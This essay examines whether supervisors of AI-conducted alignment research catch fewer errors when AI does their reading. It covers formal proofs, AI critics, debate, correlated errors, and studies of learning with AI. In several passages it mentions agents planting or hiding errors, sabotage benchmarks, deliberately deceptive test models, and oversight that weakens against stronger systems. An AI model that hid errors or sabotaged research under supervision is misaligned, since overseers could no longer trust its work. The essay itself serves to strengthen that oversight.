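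Khanna, Putterman and Song say that the main ideas in their paper were "entirely generated by AI", and that they verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their account in a November 2026 blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three researchers therefore both wrote the paper and supervised the AI, whereas the Yang–Mills committee had no part in producing the proof it examined.

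A supervisor who is also an author has some advantages. To simplify an argument, a person has to work out which parts of it are necessary, and is likely to find hidden gaps while doing so. This resembles the effortful processing that helps people remember what they read, so the authors may also have learned more than they would have by approving a finished proof. But authors want their result to be true, and nobody outside the team has to agree before they post it. Aaronson does not say whether the three researchers found any mistakes in the AI's ideas.

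Other computer scientists describe similar arrangements. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), which also concerns spanning trees, Claude Opus 5.5 found the first version of an algorithm and a result about how hard the problem is. The researchers simplified the algorithm and replaced one of its components. They also connected the hardness result to an earlier paper, a small but direct example of people adding knowledge of the literature to an AI's findings.

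*Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra for part of its literature review, then checked every cited result against the original source. This takes longer than trusting the AI but much less time than finding the papers unaided. It would catch a misquoted theorem, but not the omission of a relevant paper. AI models also helped with some of the proofs in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), and the researchers released Lean files so that a computer could verify the shortest-path results.

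These short disclosures all describe how people checked the work, but none lists the errors found. They show that specialists still check AI-generated mathematics, but not how often the specialists' knowledge of earlier papers changed the outcome.

Alignment research usually has no equivalent of Lean to guarantee that each step of an argument is correct. If five experts had to correct the statement of a theorem whose proof a computer had already verified, a claim such as "this model is honest" will need at least as much expert judgement. Supervisors would have to decide what honesty means, whether the experiment measures it, and whether the results apply to other situations.

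### A test that nobody seems to have run

A 2025 research agenda proposed directly measuring how well supervisors of alignment research catch errors. In a blinded test, researchers would give AI safety specialists faulty research or a faulty model and see whether they found the flaws. Specialists who missed fairly simple flaws would be unlikely to find complex ones.

The agenda's author now thinks the experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form, but has not published the reasons. Two experienced researchers who heard an early outline were more confident that the question was worth testing than that this design would answer it. The author is no longer actively pursuing the project.

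One likely difficulty is that people who know they are being tested may search harder than they would at work. Another is that the test's flaws have to resemble the ones agents really produce, and if Bowkis and colleagues are right, those are the flaws people find hardest to imagine.

Recruiting enough participants is another obstacle. If delegated reading lowered the share of errors that supervisors catch from 33% to 22%, and each person checked one paper with one planted error, an experiment would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting several errors in each paper, as in the experiments on medical reviewers, would reduce that number, but few alignment researchers have time to spare.

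The agenda's author regards an experiment by Marks and others as the most similar related project. In that experiment, several teams investigated a model that had been tampered with. It tested methods for examining a model's inner workings, rather than people's ability to judge research. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark by Gan and others for detecting and fixing sabotage in machine-learning code. The benchmark covers deliberate tampering but not the unintentional reasoning mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

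In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues suggested a similar test for future research. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. They also suggested using tasks that experts can judge easily but non-experts cannot, so that the experts' answers could be treated as correct.

Nobody appears to have published results from a blinded test of this kind with alignment researchers. The tests proposed so far don't vary how participants learned the literature, so they would measure how many errors supervisors miss, but not whether delegating the reading makes them miss more.

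## How can reading be delegated without weakening supervision?

Research teams have to decide how to use AI before anyone has measured whether delegated reading makes supervisors miss more errors. They can add checks to catch errors that a less well-read supervisor would miss, and they can delegate in ways that leave the supervisor knowing more.

### The case for relying on other checks

If other checks caught enough errors, it would matter much less what a supervisor had read. The philosopher Carlsmith gives reasons to hope for this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), where he sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to improve a single number, such as a model's error rate. Next comes what he calls normal science, including most of biology and physics. Scientists have to interpret its results, but they keep correcting their mistakes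 with experiments and mathematics, and Carlsmith thinks their record is fairly strong. The hardest kind is conceptual research, such as philosophy, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it.

Carlsmith argues that much of alignment research is normal science. AI systems could therefore do much of it under adequate supervision, including research on how to better evaluate the conceptual part. He does not discuss how much supervisors read, but if he is right, experiments and proofs could make up for many gaps in a supervisor's knowledge.

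### Formal proof

A proof checker such as Lean catches every invalid step in a proof, however little the supervisor knows. She still has to judge whether the theorem as stated in Lean means what the researchers intended.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from a standard theorem, which implies that a continuous curve over a closed interval has a highest point. A correct translation into Lean states that there is one point at least as high as all the others. A small change in word order changes this to "for every point, some point is at least as high." That is trivially true, since every point is as high as itself, and Lean would accept a proof of it. In a pilot study of graduate-level mathematics, 19% of the translations by a leading AI system changed the meaning. *Lean Atlas* (2026) cites similar mistakes in translations of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including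 missing assumptions and versions that turned out to be different problems.

Even so, a proof checker saves a supervisor much work, because a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) manually compared only the riskiest statements with their intended meaning. But this comparison takes expertise, as the Yang–Mills committee found, and few claims in alignment research are precise enough to state in Lean.

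### Held-out tests and replication

Researchers can keep some test data away from an agent until it has finished its work. This catches methods that did well by luck or exploited quirks of the data the agent could see, but not a flaw that both sets of data share. In the invented case of the flawed benchmark, suppose the team had held back 200 of the 1,000 questions at random. In about 40 of them, the right answer would have been much longer than the other options, so the new method would still have appeared to gain about eight points. To expose the flaw, someone would have to hold back questions whose options were all the same length, and would need a reason to think of doing so.

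Replication catches results that nobody can obtain again, which are common in ordinary science. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which researchers could reproduce the results of only 26% of 204 papers in the journal *Science*, and another in which a researcher reproduced 63.5% of 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone.

Agents can now do some of this work cheaply. *FactReview* (2026) describes an AI system that checks a paper's claims against earlier literature, the paper's own derivations and, where possible, its code. One paper presented a program that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. FactReview ran the program on the same scene with two instructions, "university campus" and "industrial district". Both times, the program sent identical descriptions to the part that draws the scene, which a reader could not have learned from the paper's results.

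FactReview got valid evidence by running the code for only 8 of the 28 papers that included code, mostly because files were missing or software failed. A team should find it easier to rerun its own agents' experiments, since it already has the files. But rerunning the hypothetical lie-detection experiment would give 97% again. The supervisor has to know to ask for a different experiment, using lies the model wasn't prompted to tell.

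### AI critics

An AI critic can also compare a paper with the literature, which makes it the most direct substitute for a well-read supervisor. How well it does this depends on the field and on whether it opens the cited papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports how often AI systems found different types of errors planted in recent papers. On astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found about 80% of numerical errors and 76% of mathematical ones, but only 18% of errors in how the paper described earlier work. A system that had to download and read the cited papers found 47% of the errors about earlier work. On machine-learning papers, the best systems found up to 60% of such errors, perhaps because the models already knew that literature better. False alarms were below 10% for most systems, but the benchmark did not test whether critics could judge a paper's novelty or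 importance.

Removing FactReview's literature check lowered the share of known problems it found by 14.6 percentage points, more than removing any other check did. This supports the claim that knowledge of earlier work helps expose errors. It also weakens the worry about delegation, because here a machine supplied that knowledge.

AI reviewers also find mistakes that experts have missed in their own work. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials of a Google tool at two major computer science conferences, where 35.4% of theory-paper authors reported gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

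Critics do less well when an error lies in the reasoning. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system found 27% of the alterations, though it ran on a small model and a leading model might do much better. In some of the failures, the system had noted the error while reading but left it out of its final review. Teams that automate research do not yet rely on such critics alone. *FARS* (2026) describes a fully automated research system whose developers recruited human experts to review its papers. They explained that existing AI reviewers were not designed to detect invented results or methods that differ from the code.

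A supervisor who uses a critic still has to decide which of its objections matter. She also has to keep looking when it raises none, which the radiologists in the mammogram experiments often failed to do.

### Debate and other forms of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods, which often use AI, let people judge work they could not judge unaided. In debate, one of the best-known proposals, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person chooses between them. The hope is that a person who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it when one system points it out in the other's argument.

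*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one.

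This is a real gain, but people who had read a debate still did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker AI models gained much less from judging debates, and some did worse, so a team can't simply replace the human judge with a weaker model.

Earlier experiments reviewed by Carro and colleagues gave mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A supervisor who hasn't read the literature is in some ways like the judge who can't see the text, so debate might help her more than it would help a well-read colleague. But she would rely on the debaters to raise the right papers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward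 Stronger Models* (2026) also cites research in which debate was the most successful of four oversight methods, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

Bowkis and colleagues identify two limits that better debaters would not remove. Scalable oversight usually breaks a hard question into easier ones, but some parts still need judgement. For example, a team might train a small model to deceive people and then test a lie detector on it. Someone has to decide how far the result applies to a much larger model that nobody trained to deceive. Breaking up the question helps only if people can judge each part better than the whole.

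The other limit arises when the answers are combined. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no satisfactory way to account for uncertain assumptions that several answers share.

Carlsmith also doubts that oversight methods can make up for a complete lack of expertise. He doesn't expect a large team of untrained online workers to evaluate new string theory research, even if they can divide up the task and listen to AI systems debate the research. A supervisor who has stopped reading is far better placed to evaluate research in her field than those workers are, but her advantage shrinks as the research moves beyond what she learned.

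### How much does a second checker help?

A team might accept that each supervisor will catch fewer errors, and add a second supervisor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents write 20 papers and each paper has a 30% chance of containing one serious error. The team can then expect six serious errors.

| Who checks the papers | Errors left, on average |
|---|---|
| One person who finds 50% | 3 |
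| One person who finds 40% | 3.6 |
| Two people who each find 40%, independently | 2.16 |
| Two people who each find 40% and relied on the same AI survey | 2.7 |
| Three people who each find 40% and relied on the same AI survey | 2.27 |

If a supervisor is checking work that contains six errors, and delegating the reading lowers her detection rate from 50% to 40%, she misses an average of 3.6 errors instead of 3. Adding an independent second checker who also catches 40% more than makes up for this. Both miss the same error 36% of the time (60% of 60%), so an average of 2.16 errors remain.

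The gain shrinks if both people relied on the same AI survey. Suppose the survey covers the problems behind three of the six errors. Each checker finds 70% of the covered errors and 10% of the others, so each still finds 40% overall. Together they miss 9% of the covered errors and 81% of the others, leaving an average of 0.27 + 2.43 = 2.7 errors undetected. About nine tenths of those are errors the survey didn't cover. Three people using the same survey would still miss slightly more errors than two independent checkers.

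AI critics often miss the same errors. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, nine set-ups of general-purpose models each missed between 29% and 64% of the planted errors. If their misses had been independent, fewer than 0.1% of the errors would have escaped all nine, but 9% did. Combining different models still helped, since the best set-up alone missed 29%, but running the same model three times found no additional errors.

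Using a second critic from another company may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as judges of other models' answers, found about as much overlap between companies as within them.

People who consult the same AI may also make more similar judgments. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advice made participants' choices converge. The advice also made their errors smaller on questions with a correct answer, so convergence isn't necessarily bad, but it becomes a problem when the AI is wrong or leaves something out. The experiment did not involve checking research, and nobody seems to have measured how much two supervisors' errors overlap after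 they read the same survey.

A team can reduce the overlap by having its checkers prepare differently. For example, one could read an AI-written survey while another reads a few of the papers in full.

### What happens when an AI withholds the answer

The other way to protect supervision is to change how people use AI so that they learn more while they delegate. The main experimental test of this is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school different kinds of help during mathematics practice sessions, then tested them without any.

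The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students solved practice problems and then took an exam with very similar problems. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, others with a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, and a third group with an AI tutor. Both tools were built on GPT-4, but the tutor was instructed to give hints rather than answers, and teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes.

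| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had no AI, while those who had used the guided tutor did about as well as students without AI. The scores for the two AI groups are adjusted estimates.

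Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?" The chatbot answered only about half of the practice problems correctly and might have taught students its mistakes, but they did not clearly lose more on exam problems where it had more often got the matching practice problem wrong. The chatbot group did not realise they had learned less, and the tutor group thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

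This is good evidence that the design of an AI tool can prevent harm, but it does not show that the tutor improved learning. The tutor's design is also hard to copy for a literature review, because the teachers knew the answers and the usual mistakes, whereas a newcomer to a research field often has nobody to prepare such a guide. A senior colleague could write a short list of known mistakes for the AI to ask the newcomer about, though nobody appears to have tested this.

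Unrestricted chatbots do not always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) used a task closer to a literature review. 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who could not on a test immediately afterwards. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, although that difference was not quite statistically significant. They had also spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching.

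The time limit may explain much of the contrast with more worrying results. Both groups studied for about the same time, so the AI users spent the effort they saved on learning more about the topic. A researcher who uses AI to finish sooner won't get that benefit. The students who had the AI do the work wrote much better essays than the control group at first, but had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote without AI. This group probably had fewer than ten students, and they had chosen to work this way.

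Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered people towards using the same AI tool more actively. Test scores improved in four of them, including the one by Kreijkes and colleagues, which required participants to take notes. In one of the other two, written guidance stopped some students from pasting in their questions but did not raise their exam scores. Simply telling researchers to use AI thoughtfully may therefore achieve little.

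Larger gains may come from teachers who design AI exercises for their own students. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, randomly assigned classes, with 7,200 students in total, to start using such exercises immediately or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, but they also added practice questions, simulations and exam preparation, and Li and colleagues could not tell which of these helped. In a later trial by Bastani's group at ten Taipei high schools, described in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, all students had an AI tutor, and those who also had practice problems matched to their progress scored 0.15 standard deviations higher.

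### Ways to delegate a literature review

None of these experiments involved researchers reviewing their own field, so every recommendation for them is partly a guess. The best-supported one is that researchers use AI to find papers but read the important ones themselves. In the ACT reading experiment, people understood less when they had only an AI summary, but not when they used a chatbot alongside the full text. The newcomer in the invented case could ask an AI system which papers describe failures of lie-detecting probes, then read those papers herself. The system may miss some of these papers, and she would be unlikely to notice.

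She could also read a few key papers before she sees any summary. She would then have to work out for herself what the papers have in common and why they disagree, much as Li's students attempted problems before seeing answers. This is only a proposal, though, and without an overview she may not know which papers are important or why. A list of papers with a sentence on each might be enough to get started.

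*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a university course with a stricter rule: students may use AI at every stage of a literature review, but must be able to explain and defend every claim they submit. They also learn to adjust their checking to the tool, looking up every reference that a general chatbot supplies but only a quarter of the details that a specialised tool extracts directly from papers. By the end, students felt much more confident about detecting invented material, but Gogovi reports no test of whether they had become better at it. Bastani's students show why such confidence is weak evidence of improvement.

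To protect against automation bias, a supervisor could write down her expectations before she opens an agent's results. For the probe paper, she might note where the dishonest answers should come from, how accurate earlier probes were, and what else could produce a high score. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) describes a theoretical trade-off in which making a judgement before seeing AI advice can add independent information, but seeing the advice early can supply knowledge the supervisor lacks. Writing down expectations should therefore help an expert more than a newcomer, whose list may leave out the problem she needs to look for.

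*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned experiment that could provide a direct test. Students will review a paper and lock their reviews. Some will then receive AI feedback, while others will continue alone for the same length of time. The experiment will measure whether the feedback helps students find major problems without adding false ones or leading them to abandon correct judgements.

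Supervisors could also review some papers without AI help, as airline pilots practise for emergencies in simulators. The case for this rests on an analogy with pilots, whose recent practice predicted how precisely they flew by hand. Nobody has shown that regular unaided reviewing preserves a researcher's judgement, but it would at least give the team reviews to compare with AI-assisted ones. Choosing the papers at random would prevent supervisors from picking those they already understand.

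Reviewing papers unaided gives a supervisor little feedback, because nobody knows how many errors a real paper contains. If errors were planted, she would learn which ones she had missed, and her team could see whether her detection rate was falling. Planting errors may be more useful for measuring detection than for improving it, since the BMJ's training for reviewers had only a small effect, which was no longer clear six months later.

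Good drills take some effort to make. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so easy that AI models found nearly all of them, and making it harder meant deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. Agents can do much of this work. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, AI models wrote the errors at three levels of difficulty, and a program checked each edit. A team would also have to keep the altered papers separate from its real ones, or it could rely on its own planted mistakes.

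The hidden-error test that Bowkis and colleagues propose would be a larger version of such a drill. They also suggest having an agent condense many papers into a few new ones that people could check and keep up with. The developers would score the condensed papers by how well a different agent could use them to predict the original papers' conclusions. Nobody appears to have tried this with supervisors. A score based on conclusions might also reward leaving out warnings from the methods sections, which was the flaw in the invented survey.

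### Different advice for newcomers and experts

A newcomer has to build knowledge that an expert only has to maintain. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and others that suggests the same tool can affect the two groups differently. Senior lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later did better work without it, but junior lawyers did not. The senior lawyers may have known enough to see why the AI's drafts were good and learn from them. This is one study in another profession, but it fits the earlier finding that students who know less about a topic learn less from language models.

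A newcomer should therefore do more of the comparing and judging herself at first, even when an AI system could do it better. She could read several papers in full, write her own account of why they disagree, and only then ask the AI what she has missed. She should also keep questioning it after it answers, as the most successful AI users in Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment did. She still needs time with experienced colleagues, who can tell her which papers they trust and what they know that nobody has written down.

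An expert can safely delegate more in the field she knows. She knows enough to put AI summaries of new work in context, so she can spend her reading time on papers that challenge the methods she relies on. Her main risks are missing new problems and accepting a paper that looks finished without applying what she knows. Occasionally reviewing work without AI and writing down what she expects would address these risks more directly than reading more papers. When she moves to a new subfield, she needs the newcomer's approach again, at least for the methods she will have to judge.

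### What this costs in time

Nobody can read everything, and reading takes time away from checking. If a careful reading takes three hours, the eighty papers in the newcomer's survey would take 240 hours, or six working weeks. Ten papers would take less than a week, but if she picked them at random, she would have only a one-in-three chance of including any of the three that describe the trap. Her choice of papers therefore matters a great deal, and AI search can help her make it.

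Reviewing papers without AI is also slow. *FactReview* reports a study of 36 papers in which ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience took an average of 95.6 minutes per paper without AI and found 5.6 known problems. With the FactReview system's report, they took 24.8 minutes and found 9.4. The comparison probably overstates the system's advantage, because its own software helped draw up the list of claims from which the known problems came, but the roughly fourfold difference in time still matters.

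At those speeds, a supervisor would need about 32 hours to review 20 papers alone and just over 8 hours with the AI reports. If she reviewed two of the 20 alone and the rest with AI, she would need between 10 and 11 hours. The unaided reviews would add a little over two hours per batch, which seems reasonable if they help to preserve her judgement or reveal that it is declining.

A team can also share the reading. For each method or measure that its conclusions depend on, one member could read the main papers and the strongest criticisms in full, while the others rely on summaries. This would take each person far less time than reading everything, and their errors would probably overlap less than if they had all read the same survey.
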